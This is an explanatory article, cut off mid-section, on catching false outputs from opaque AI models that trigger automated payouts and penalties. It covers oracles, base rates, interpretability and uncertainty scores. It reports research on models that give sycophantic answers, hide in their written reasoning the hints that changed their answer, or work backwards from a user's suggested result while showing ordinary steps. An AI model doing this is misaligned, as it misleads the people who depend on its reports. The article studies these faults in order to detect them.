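# Detecting False Outputs from Opaque AI Models That Feed Automated Decisions

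## What counts as a false output, and what can it set off?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or carry out decisions with little or no human involvement. Insurers use it to settle claims, welfare agencies to look for fraud, and traders to place orders. Older systems worked from data entered by people or instruments, such as a date of birth or a temperature reading. Many newer ones depend on an artificial intelligence (AI) model, which takes in material that an ordinary program cannot handle, such as a photograph, a case file or a page of news, and returns a statement about it. The software then treats the statement as a fact. If the statement is false, money can go to the wrong person or someone can lose a payment they were due, and often nobody can tell from the model why it produced that answer. Research on catching false outputs draws on machine learning, statistics,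 cryptography and law.

### The chain from input to consequence

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes an automated decision as a chain. Somebody has an intention, for example that a car should stop at stop signs. A program takes an input (the camera feed) and produces an output (the signal to brake). Any link can fail. The program may not capture the intention, it may run on a different input from the one its owner has in mind, or the output may not come from that program.

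A program that uses an AI model can be split into two parts. The *source model* turns the input into an output, such as "flight cancelled". The *decision rule*, which may be a computer program, a contract or an office procedure, determines the consequence of that output. The rule is often a single line that anyone can check, such as "if cancelled, pay". The source model is usually opaque: its users, and often its developers, cannot reliably tell why it produced an output. Even if the decision rule has no errors, every false output will still trigger its consequence.

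Most source models are either classifiers or language models. A classifier assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels, usually with a score. For a benefit claim, it might return "fraud, 0.83", and someone has to choose how high a score triggers the decision rule. A language model generates text one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece and picks one. If asked whether an airline cancelled a flight, it returns a sentence, and the decision rule must extract a yes or no from it. A second run on the same question can return a different sentence. Neither kind of model looks up the answer in a table of facts, although a language model may have documents to work from.

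### Flight insurance and the oracle problem

Flight insurance is a small-scale example of the whole chain. In 2017 the insurer AXA launched Fizzy, which, according to SiliconANGLE's *AXA utilizes Ethereum blockchain for new flight delay insurance product* (2017), matched its policies against global air traffic databases and paid automatically for delays of more than two hours. Laurent Benichou, a research director at AXA, told Dawn Sit in an interview that customers had no claim to report, because AXA had delegated the decision on compensation to an independent network. In this kind of cover, which insurers call parametric, an agreed, measurable event triggers the payment, whatever loss the customer suffered. Parametric cover suits automation because, as Mik (2023) explains in *Smart Contracts and the “Oracle Problem” in the Context of InsurTech*, traditional insurance needs a claims investigator,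 who brings back the human discretion that the automation was supposed to remove.

AXA has since discontinued Fizzy, which relied on structured flight data. Allen and colleagues suggest that language models could extend automatic cover to messier evidence, such as police reports or a repair shop's inspection notes. A hypothetical successor to Fizzy pays customers a fixed sum if the airline cancels their flight. A language model processes airline notices and news articles and outputs "cancelled" or "not cancelled", and the decision rule pays if the output is "cancelled". A payment for a flight that departed is a *false trigger*, a consequence set off because the output was false. A missing payment for a flight that the airline did cancel is a *false block*. The *ground truth* is what the best independent evidence shows, and here that evidence might be the airport's departure records.

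Fizzy ran on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. Programs on the ledger, called smart contracts, run automatically, and the computers in the network repeat each step to confirm the result. A smart contract cannot check the airline's website itself. The computers would ask at different times and might receive different answers, so their copies would no longer agree (Kota, 2026, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*). An outside service, called an *oracle*, has to supply the fact and write it to the ledger.

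The *oracle problem* is that the ledger cannot verify whether the fact it receives is true. Oraclize, an early service, attached cryptographic proof that its data had come unaltered from the stated source. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, points out that such a proof doesn't show that the data are true. He considers the problem more one of knowledge than of engineering, and he doubts that AI can remove it, because a model depends on the integrity of its inputs just as a smart contract does. Allen and colleagues are slightly less concerned, arguing that a trustworthy source is often a strong proxy for trustworthy data. Their argument is easier to accept for a weather station than for a language model that summarises the news.

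False facts fed to smart contracts have already caused large losses. Kota cites over $400 million lost in 2022 to 41 attacks that manipulated oracles in blockchain finance. An insurer's ordinary payment server depends on its source model the way a smart contract depends on its oracle, but the insurer can at least try to recall a bank transfer, while a completed blockchain payment is normally irreversible.

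### Five ways an output can be false

The most obvious kind of false output is one that is wrong about the world. In 2025 an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body of the US government, built an AI tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could do without, and it flagged more than 2,000. ProPublica found that the tool had valued over a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Experts who examined the code for ProPublica criticised its use of older, general-purpose models and its failure to process the whole text of each contract. The engineer said he had known that other people would vet the list before any final decision. Where such vetting works, it prevents a false output from causing a false trigger.

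Missing evidence can produce the same fault without any visible sign of it. Kota had three language models settle questions from a prediction market, an exchange where people trade contracts on whether an event will happen. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. The search had returned ten articles listing confirmed hosts, none of which mentioned Powell. He did host, but all three models answered no, and a reviewer would have found little to object to in their reasoning.

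Outputs can also be out of date. Another of Kota's questions was whether the S&P 500, an index of American shares, would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and January 2026. It did, but all ten retrieved documents were forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and the models treated the lack of a reported crossing as evidence that none had occurred. This fault can be hard to separate from others. On a question about a budget bill that would cut Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, by at least $800 billion, the models added up the estimates correctly but still answered no, because no document confirmed that the bill had become law. Kota classes this as a shared bias in interpretation, but it could equally count as stale evidence, since one later article reporting the signature would have settled the question.

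A model may have all the facts and still misread the rule's wording. One market paid out if "Star" appeared on a Taylor Swift album, and the criteria made clear that this meant the word in the lyrics. One of Kota's models took it to mean a performer named Star and answered no, with a stated confidence of 0.75.

The same fault appeared on a far larger scale in the cancellation of American humanities grants in 2025. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, submitted short grant descriptions to ChatGPT with a standard prompt that asked for a yes or no on whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) found that Fox never defined DEI for the model and did not know how it would interpret the term. He was looking for more grants to end among those that the agency's own staff had rated "not applicable". ChatGPT returned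 a yes for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, with the explanation that it would give insight into Jewish thought. Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*, reports that the model flagged 1,057 of 1,163 proposals. The museum wanted new heating and air-conditioning equipment to preserve its collections. The model flagged only one of the ten other proposals that concerned such equipment.

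It is hard to say how many of those answers were false because, without a definition of DEI, there is no settled ground truth. The closest substitute is the staff's ratings. A false answer also doesn't prove a false trigger, since some of the more than 1,400 grants that the government ended might have been ended whatever ChatGPT returned. The agency's acting chairman wrote to Fox that many projects on the list were harmless as far as DEI was concerned, but that DOGE also wanted cuts to reduce the deficit. Government lawyers argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. According to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026), the judge rejected this argument, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument for purposes of this project".

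Another kind of false output is one that didn't come from the model it is attributed to. The insurer believes that the model it tested produced the word "cancelled", but a contractor had substituted a cheaper model, or somebody had changed the word on its way to the payment system. Allen and colleagues note that organisations have been suspected of running a different program from the one they claim to run. Such cases lack *computational integrity*, the assurance that a stated model, run on a stated input, produced the output. The word may still be true of the flight, but the accuracy the insurer measured on the original model no longer applies.

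Finally, a model can output a statement while internally representing the opposite. A neural network computes long lists of numbers, its *activations*, as it produces an answer, and these may carry the information that the flight departed even though the text reads "cancelled". One possible cause is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever is pressing them. Kota cites a measurement that found it in 58% of cases across several leading models. But a sycophantic answer does not establish that the model represented the truth. Somebody has to examine the activations to find out, because the text alone is not enough.

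For the insurer, the five faults and the checks suited to them would look like this:

| The output... | In the flight example | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| is wrong about the world | The model confuses flight 418 with flight 481 | Comparison with independent records, such as the airport's |
| is out of date | The airline cancels at noon and reinstates the flight at two | Dates on the evidence, and a second query just before payment |
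| is wrong about the rule's wording | The policy excludes flights that leave a day late, and the model counts them as cancelled | Test cases that the policy's drafters have already decided |
| comes from another model, or somebody altered it | A contractor runs a cheaper model | Proof of which model ran, on which input |
| contradicts the model's internal representation | The activations resemble those for flights that departed | A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations |

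### Why half the payouts can be false

Suppose the insurer covers 10,000 flights, airlines cancel 200 of them, and the model is right 98% of the time for both cancelled and departed flights. This is a generous assumption, since the best of Kota's set-ups answered 83% of its questions correctly.

The model is right about 98% of the 200 cancelled flights, which makes 196 correct payouts and leaves 4 passengers without their money. It is wrong about 2% of the 9,800 flights that departed, which is also 196 flights.

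| | Airline cancelled | Flight departed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs "cancelled" | 196 correct payouts | 196 false triggers | 392 |
| Model outputs "not cancelled" | 4 false blocks | 9,604 correct refusals | 9,608 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

So half of all payouts are false. The cause is the *base rate*, the share of flights that airlines cancel in the first place, which is 2% here. Departed flights outnumber cancelled ones by 49 to 1, and a small error rate on a very large group yields as many "cancelled" outputs as a high success rate on a small one. The *false positive rate* is the share of departed flights for which the model outputs "cancelled" (2%). *Precision* is the share of "cancelled" outputs that are true (50%). With *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of real cancellations that the model catches and *f* for the false positive rate, the relation is:

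precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Precision can change a lot with the base rate, even when the model stays the same. During a strike that grounds 20% of flights, precision rises to 92%. In a calm month with cancellations at 0.2%, it falls to 9%. To reach 90% precision at the ordinary base rate, the insurer would have to cut the false positive rate from 2% to about 0.22% without missing any more real cancellations.

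Accuracy, the share of all outputs that are right, shows none of this. It is 98% in the example, but it would also be 98% for a program that output "not cancelled" for every flight without processing any notices. That program would never pay anyone, so it would have no false triggers and 200 false blocks.

The insurer might add a detector that gives each "cancelled" output a suspicion score, and hold back the most suspicious outputs. The usual summary of such a detector is its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it scores a random false output as more suspicious than a random true one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With 196 false and 196 true payouts, there are 38,416 ways to pair a false one with a true one, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 ranks about 34,600 of those pairs correctly.

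Detectors with the same AUROC can behave quite differently in use. For example, one detector might only label outputs "suspicious" or "fine", and label 90% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones suspicious. It has an AUROC of 0.9, stops about 176 false payouts and delays about 20 correct ones. Another detector, also with an AUROC of 0.9, might rank 80% of the false outputs as more suspicious than all other outputs but be unable to tell the remaining false ones from true ones. It stops 157 false payouts without delaying any correct ones. After that, each additional false payout it stops delays about five correct ones.

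AUROC also does not account for the base rate. If the insurer ran the two-label detector on all 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are false, and its rates stayed the same, it would flag 180 false outputs and 980 true ones, and more than five in six alarms would be mistaken. Screening only the payouts avoids this but leaves the 4 false blocks unchecked.

### Who loses, and who notices

If each payout is $300, the false triggers cost the insurer $58,800, the same amount as the correct payouts. Across 10,000 policies, total payouts average $11.76 per policy, compared with $6.00 if the model made no errors, and customers will eventually pay the difference through higher premiums. People paid by mistake have little reason to report it. The insurer may well notice that it made 392 payouts when it expected around 200, but those totals don't show which payouts were false.

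A false block denies $300 to one passenger who is stuck at an airport. She knows better than the insurer what happened. But such a product is sold on the promise that she won't have to make a claim, so she may wait for a payment that never comes or forget that she had a policy. Four missing payments are not noticeable in the insurer's accounts.

When the consequence is a penalty, however, the person harmed by a false trigger notices immediately. Someone whose benefit stops because a classifier wrongly output "fraud" may still be unable to prove anything, as claimants in Michigan found when an automated system wrongly accused them of unemployment fraud. A false block lets a fraudster keep the benefit, and the fraudster doesn't report the error. Grant holders were in the same position as the claimants. The museum had already begun its heating project when its grant was terminated, and its director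 told Rogelberg that it recovered about 70% of the award.

An accuracy figure weights false triggers and false blocks equally, though the insurer can trade one for the other. It could require two independent news reports before paying, which would reduce false triggers but increase false blocks, shifting part of the loss from itself to stranded passengers. It would also need a way to measure the result. Complaints are the easiest source, but they would reveal at most about 4 of its 200 errors.

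## Why can developers not read the reason for an output from the model?

To find out why the insurer paid a customer $300, someone can read the decision rule, "if cancelled, pay", and check which output it received. The source model contains no line like that. Its developers chose a type of network, training examples and a procedure that adjusts the network until its outputs fit the examples well enough. They did not choose how the network tells a cancelled flight from a delayed one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that models develop their own strategies during training, which "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

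### Weights, activations and superposition

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its *weights*, adds up the results and passes on the total as its activation, often after replacing a negative total with zero. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations change with the input. A developer can print out all the weights and activations. Together they describe the calculation completely, but there are billions of them and none has a label such as "flight cancelled".

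Neurons in language models rarely seem to stand for a single concept, which makes it harder to read the reason for an output from them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, code and proper names, depending on the context. An airline notice contains most of these, so a developer who finds that neuron active learns very little.

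The usual explanation for this is *superposition*. A network needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, and it can do so by encoding each concept as a pattern across several neurons and letting the patterns overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by a team at Anthropic, studied this by training small networks to represent five concepts in two dimensions and varying how rarely each concept occurred.

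*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses a simpler illustration, with three colours and two neurons. Red is the pair of activations (0, 1), green is (−0.87, −0.5) and blue is (0.87, −0.5). Drawn as arrows, the three pairs are at equal angles to one another. To measure how much of a colour is present, the network multiplies each current activation by the matching number in that colour's pair and adds the two products. For pure red, the results are 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the others, and replacing negative results with zero gives exactly the right answer. If red and green are both present, the activations add up to (−0.87, 0.5). After negative results are replaced with zero, the results are 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and 0 for blue, which are the right colours at half their true strength.

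Overlap therefore causes few problems as long as the concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most concepts in language. But overlap makes individual neurons hard to interpret. The second neuron in the example reacts to all three colours, and its value is the same for green and blue.

### What access to the code would change

*How the machine ‘thinks’* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. Companies and governments keep some systems secret. Most people lack the technical training to understand the code. The third source is machine learning itself, because training produces a calculation that does not follow the steps of human reasoning. The paper covers systems that include credit card fraud detection and the algorithms that determine who qualifies for insurance or a loan.

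Access to the code and the weights removes the secrecy but not the lack of training, although a claimant's lawyer can hire an expert. Even the expert still faces the mismatch with human reasoning. Anthropic has every weight of its own models and employs specialists to study them, but it still has to run experiments to find out how Claude adds two numbers. The weights of ChatGPT would not have shown Justin Fox how it interpreted "DEI", even if OpenAI had given them to him.

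### Scores for each part of the input

The most common remedy is feature attribution, which gives each part of the input (a "feature") a score for its contribution to the output. LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on all of them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum serve as the explanation. SHAP, which borrows an idea from game theory, starts from a baseline case, adds the parts of the real case one at a time and records how much each addition changes the output. Because the order of the additions affects these changes, SHAP averages them over the possible orders. As *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) points out, LIME and SHAP use only the model's inputs and outputs. Gradient methods instead use the network's internals to calculate how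 fast the output changes as each input changes slightly.

These methods can contradict each other even when none of them contains a mistake. Suppose a fraud classifier gives a score of 0.1 to a claimant with no warning signs, and 0.9 to anyone with a recent change of address, a mismatch in reported income, or both. For a claimant with both signs, removing either one alone leaves the score at 0.9, so by that method neither sign contributed anything. SHAP gives each sign 0.4 if the baseline is a claimant with neither, because the first sign added raises the score by 0.8, the second adds nothing, and SHAP averages the two possible orders. If the baseline is a claimant who has also recently changed address, the score starts at 0.9 and SHAP gives both signs zero. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) names the choice of baseline as one source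 of misinterpretation.

Krishna and colleagues measured how often this happens in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They compared how different methods ranked the parts of the same input, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP scored 0.90, while two gradient methods scored 0.001. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the study's median correlations were below 0.5 for methods that are widely treated as interchangeable. It also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a short list of intuitive properties, one of which is a form of faithfulness to the model. It recommends checking that two methods use the same output, baseline and unit of input before interpreting a disagreement. This is sensible, but it doesn't show which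 baseline is right for the claimant.

An attribution can also fail to show a developer why a model gave one output rather than another. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps of the regions of a picture that a classifier used as evidence, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. A simple model fitted to another model's outputs can also mislead, because it can reproduce them quite well while using different information. ProPublica fitted such a model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The simple model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

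### The model's own written reasoning

Language models can supply an explanation in plain English. Many write a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before the final answer. The insurer's model might write that a notice from 14:10 lists flight 418 as cancelled and that the policy covers that flight, and then output "cancelled". Researchers call such reasoning *faithful* if it matches the computation that produced the answer.

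In an early test, Lanham and colleagues cut the model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023). If the answer stops changing at some point, the rest of the reasoning probably did not contribute to it.

In later tests, researchers insert a known cause and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong option. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that option; another listed it as the answer in what looked like the question's metadata. A hint changed the answer to the wrong option in 10,276 cases. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, which leaves about 3,100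 wrong answers where the reasoning did not acknowledge the cause.

The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models, and model size explained almost none of the difference. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. These figures depend heavily on the judge. A different procedure, which searched for keywords and passed the unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from the single judge.

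Young also found, by a rough keyword count, that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An insurer that stores only the final answers would discard most of the evidence.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning which leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short text has to leave out most of what happens in a network. When they sampled 16 chains of thought for the same question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor hint rose to nearly 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for the other two. More samples made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or consisted of visual marks. They also replaced the reasoning with three dots in cases that had failed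 the hint test. In many settings more than a fifth of the answers changed, so the reasoning had affected some of the answers.

Their distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't help the insurer much. Its claims reviewer has one explanation to go by instead of 16, and the missing factor may be the one that made the output false.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models without planted hints, which are artificial. The researchers wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both. It reasoned that the river isn't south of the salt flat because India is in the northern hemisphere, and that the salt flat isn't south of the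 river because places on different continents aren't south of each other in any practical sense. Across 15 models from 2024 and 2025, the share of pairs with a systematic contradiction of this kind ranged from 0.04% to 13%. The researchers suspect a built-in bias towards yes or no, which the reasoning then justifies, but they accept that the wording of a question might instead change which facts the model recalls.

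The rates were lowest for some of the models trained to reason at length. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models are significantly more likely than other models to mention the cues that influence them.

All these tests compare texts, whereas Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, changed the model's activations. They gave small models puzzles that required looking up two to six invented facts in a row, and had them write down each intermediate result. For every step, they prepared a second version of the puzzle in which that step had a different result. They copied the activations for the altered result into the original run, at the place where the model had written the step, and checked whether the final answer changed to the one the altered result implied.

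With Qwen3-4B, it did in 76.9% of cases. When they used the standard test, which edits the written text instead, the figure was 88.2%. They conclude that text-editing tests overstate faithfulness and their scores are best treated as upper limits. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B did worse as the puzzles grew longer, falling from 68.4% with two steps to 29.7% with six. These are small models and artificial puzzles, so the percentages may not apply to a model that processes airline notices.

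### Tracing the computation itself

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed attempt to follow a computation inside a commercial model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To get around superposition, they trained a substitute for part of the network. It has 30 million units, of which only a few are active at any time, and many of the units correspond to a recognisable concept. (The researchers call these units features too, though they are inside the network and not parts of the input.) For a given prompt, they calculated which units influenced which others and drew the result as a graph. They then removed the weak connections and grouped units with similar meanings.

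The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the team strengthened or suppressed groups of units in the original model and checked whether the output changed as predicted. For example, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contained an intermediate group for Texas. When the team replaced that group with the one for California, the output became "Sacramento".

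The researchers used this method to find a mechanism behind some false answers. For any question in chat format, a group of "can't answer" units is active by default. When Claude is asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, nothing counteracts these units, and it apologizes. The familiar name Michael Jordan activates a group of "known answer" units, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and Claude answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" units for the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport.

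The same thing can happen without any interference. When the researchers asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. The "known answer" units were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, although Claude lacked the fact it needed to answer. Suppressing those units strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. If the insurer's model works similarly, the name of a well-known airline might lead it to answer even when no notice mentions the flight. The insurer could test this with invented flight numbers.

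Lindsey and colleagues also compared a computation with Claude's description of it. When Claude added 36 and 59, one group of units produced an estimate near 92, while another computed the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers' explanation is that models learn to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in their training data, but learn to do arithmetic separately.

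In another case, a user asked Claude for help with a calculation that included a cosine it couldn't compute, and suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply by 5. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph showed that it got this value by working backwards from the user's 4, although its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation.

The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what was going on. It leaves out how the network moves information between words, which sometimes contained the key step. The researchers warn that the method would very likely miss an important problem if there were one.

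More recently, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three simpler tools that translate a model's activations into readable descriptions. The researchers first collected odd behaviour from models in response to largely real user prompts, and edited the prompts to find the cause. For instance, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then had Claude Opus 4.8 predict which edits would change a behaviour, with and without the tools. None of the tools improved the predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions stated that the concept caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

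The test covered two models and excluded methods that alter the activations, so it is not evidence against circuit tracing. Similar tools have helped researchers find hidden behaviour that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. But the prompt edits succeeded without access to the model's internals and cost one or two dollars per investigation. An insurer that wants to know why its model output "cancelled" could start by changing one detail of the notice at a time.

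### Does a reason show that the output is true?

The insurer can catch a false "cancelled" without knowing why the model produced it, because the airport's departure records show whether the flight left. A better explanation of the output would not by itself establish that the flight was cancelled. Lindsey and colleagues have a fairly good explanation of the Karpathy answer, which is false. The "known answer" units were also active for Michael Jordan, where the answer was true. Claude correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95, but its account of its method was wrong. In most of the cases where Young's hints misled a model into a wrong answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

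A model's explanation can expose an error when a reviewer compares it with something outside the model. If the model's reasoning cites a notice about flight 481, a reviewer can see from the booking that the customer was on flight 418. ChatGPT's stated reason for flagging the project on ancient writings made the classification look doubtful because it didn't fit the ordinary meaning of "DEI". Without an outside comparison, a plausible explanation is weak evidence. Kota's three models gave sensible reasons for their answer about Glen Powell, and all of them were wrong.

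Explanations also have uses that comparing outputs with records doesn't serve. A developer who knows that parameter names cause a model's errors can predict which other cases will go wrong and try to fix them. People who lose a benefit want a reason, and in some places they have a legal right to one. Where there is no settled ground truth, as with the humanities grants, there may be little to examine besides the reason.

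### Models that people can read

Rudin thinks that high-stakes decisions should not depend on opaque models. She argues that a separate explanation must differ from the model somewhere, because an explanation that matched it everywhere could replace it. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones. She would rather build models that a person can follow from input to output. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case and expresses doubt that any high-stakes decision needs an opaque model.

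Rudin's main example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors about each person. If people enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. Researchers have built an alternative with three if-then rules about age and the number of past crimes. According to Rudin, it predicts new arrests just as accurately, and a judge or a defendant could check it by hand. She suspects that proprietary models persist partly because nobody has found a way to make money from such simple models.

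Her other main evidence on accuracy comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The interpretable ones let the team find and correct errors in the data, and the most accurate final models were simple ones. So in her view, interpretability can improve accuracy.

This evidence comes from Rudin's own field and dates from 2018 or earlier. It mostly concerns tabular data with meaningful columns. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains for images, though she expects that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. She offers no comparable result for models that process free text.

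Flight insurance involves both sorts of data. Fizzy only had to compare a recorded delay with a limit, so an opaque model would have added nothing. Its hypothetical successor has to interpret free text, which no short list of rules can do reliably. The insurer could limit the language model to copying out the flight number, date and status, along with the sentence each came from, and use ordinary rules to decide whether the policy applies. A reviewer could compare each copied sentence with the original in a few seconds, although this would not reveal a later notice that the search had missed.

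## Do a model's signs of uncertainty reveal its errors?

The insurer cannot see why its model output "cancelled", but it may be able to find out whether the model was guessing. On some questions, a language model that is guessing gives different answers when asked more than once. A program can measure this variation without any record of whether the flight left.

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a *hallucination*. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *confabulations* for false answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers the program uses to pick each word. For instance, a model asked about the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right target and sometimes a wrong one. A model that has learned a common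 misconception gives the same false answer every time, so its error is not a confabulation.

### Token probabilities

A language model generates text one *token* (a word or word fragment) at a time. Only some providers show customers the probability of each token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. If a model produced "flight", "418" and "cancelled" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the answer would have a probability of about 0.68.

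Each additional token lowers the product of the token probabilities, which makes long answers look more uncertain than short ones. The usual correction is to average the logarithms of the probabilities, which is the basis of a popular score called *perplexity*. Farquhar and colleagues say that this correction has some practical success but little theoretical justification.

A harder problem is that the probabilities depend on wording as well as facts. "Cancelled", "the airline cancelled it" and "they called the flight off" mean the same thing to the insurer, but the model divides probability among them, so each can have a low probability even when the model would never give an answer with a different meaning. The insurer can avoid this by allowing only "cancelled" or "not cancelled" and comparing their probabilities, which gives something like a classifier's score. Even then, a fraud score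 of 0.83 doesn't necessarily mean that 83% of such claimants committed fraud. *Entropy-Tree* (2026) cites Guo and colleagues' finding that the scores of modern neural networks can poorly match how often the networks are right, even when the networks are highly accurate.

A method called P(True) has the model judge its own answer. The model first produces several answers to a question. It then receives that list along with its most probable answer, and labels that answer "true" or "false". The confidence score is the probability the model assigns to "true".

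### Confidence stated in words

If the provider hides the probabilities, the insurer can ask the model how sure it is. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) gives a typical prompt, which contains the source material, the question and the answer, and asks for a confidence score from 1 to 5. This method works with any language model and can be surprisingly effective, but it relies on the same model whose reliability is in doubt. Xiong and colleagues found that the confidence models report is systematically too high.

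A single wrong answer can't show that a model is overconfident. Kota's model that mistook "Star" for a performer's name stated a confidence of 0.75, but a model whose stated confidence was perfectly accurate would also be wrong on a quarter of its answers at 0.75. The insurer would need several hundred checked answers to find out how often the model is right when it states 0.75.

### Variation across repeated answers

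*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) introduced a check that needs only the model's text. It asks the model the same question several times and scores each sentence of the main answer by how well the other answers support it. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) describes three ways of comparing the answers: by shared word sequences, by similarity of meaning, and by questions that a program generates from the main answer. Another variant, which asks a language model to judge the consistency, worked best but needed a lot of computation. The test material was narrow, with 238 GPT-3 texts mostly about individual people.

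*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces the variation to a single number. Farquhar and colleagues developed it into a detector with three steps:

1. Run the model several times on the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model judges whether they do.
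3. Find the share *p* of each group and compute H = −Σ p ln p, where Σ means adding up over all the groups.

The original version calculates *p* from the token probabilities of the answers in each group. A *discrete* version uses the number of answers in each group instead, so it doesn't need access to the probabilities, and it performs about as well.

Suppose the insurer asks its model ten times what happened to flight 418. Seven answers mean that the airline cancelled it, two that it left a day late and one that it landed at another airport. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

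H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

Ten answers with the same meaning form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy H is 0, because ln 1 is 0. H is highest when all ten answers differ in meaning, at ln 10, or about 2.30. The insurer could hold back any payout for which the entropy of the model's answers exceeds a chosen limit.

Now suppose the model confuses flight 418 with flight 481 in the same notice on every run. All ten answers are "cancelled", but the flight has departed. H is again 0, because it measures only how much the answers differ.

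Grouping answers can also go wrong. When asked for the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. Small samples also cause errors. If a model gives a certain answer 10% of the time, ten runs will miss it in about 35% of cases, which makes the model look more consistent than it is. *SENECA* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to correct for meanings the sample missed.

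### The 2024 study

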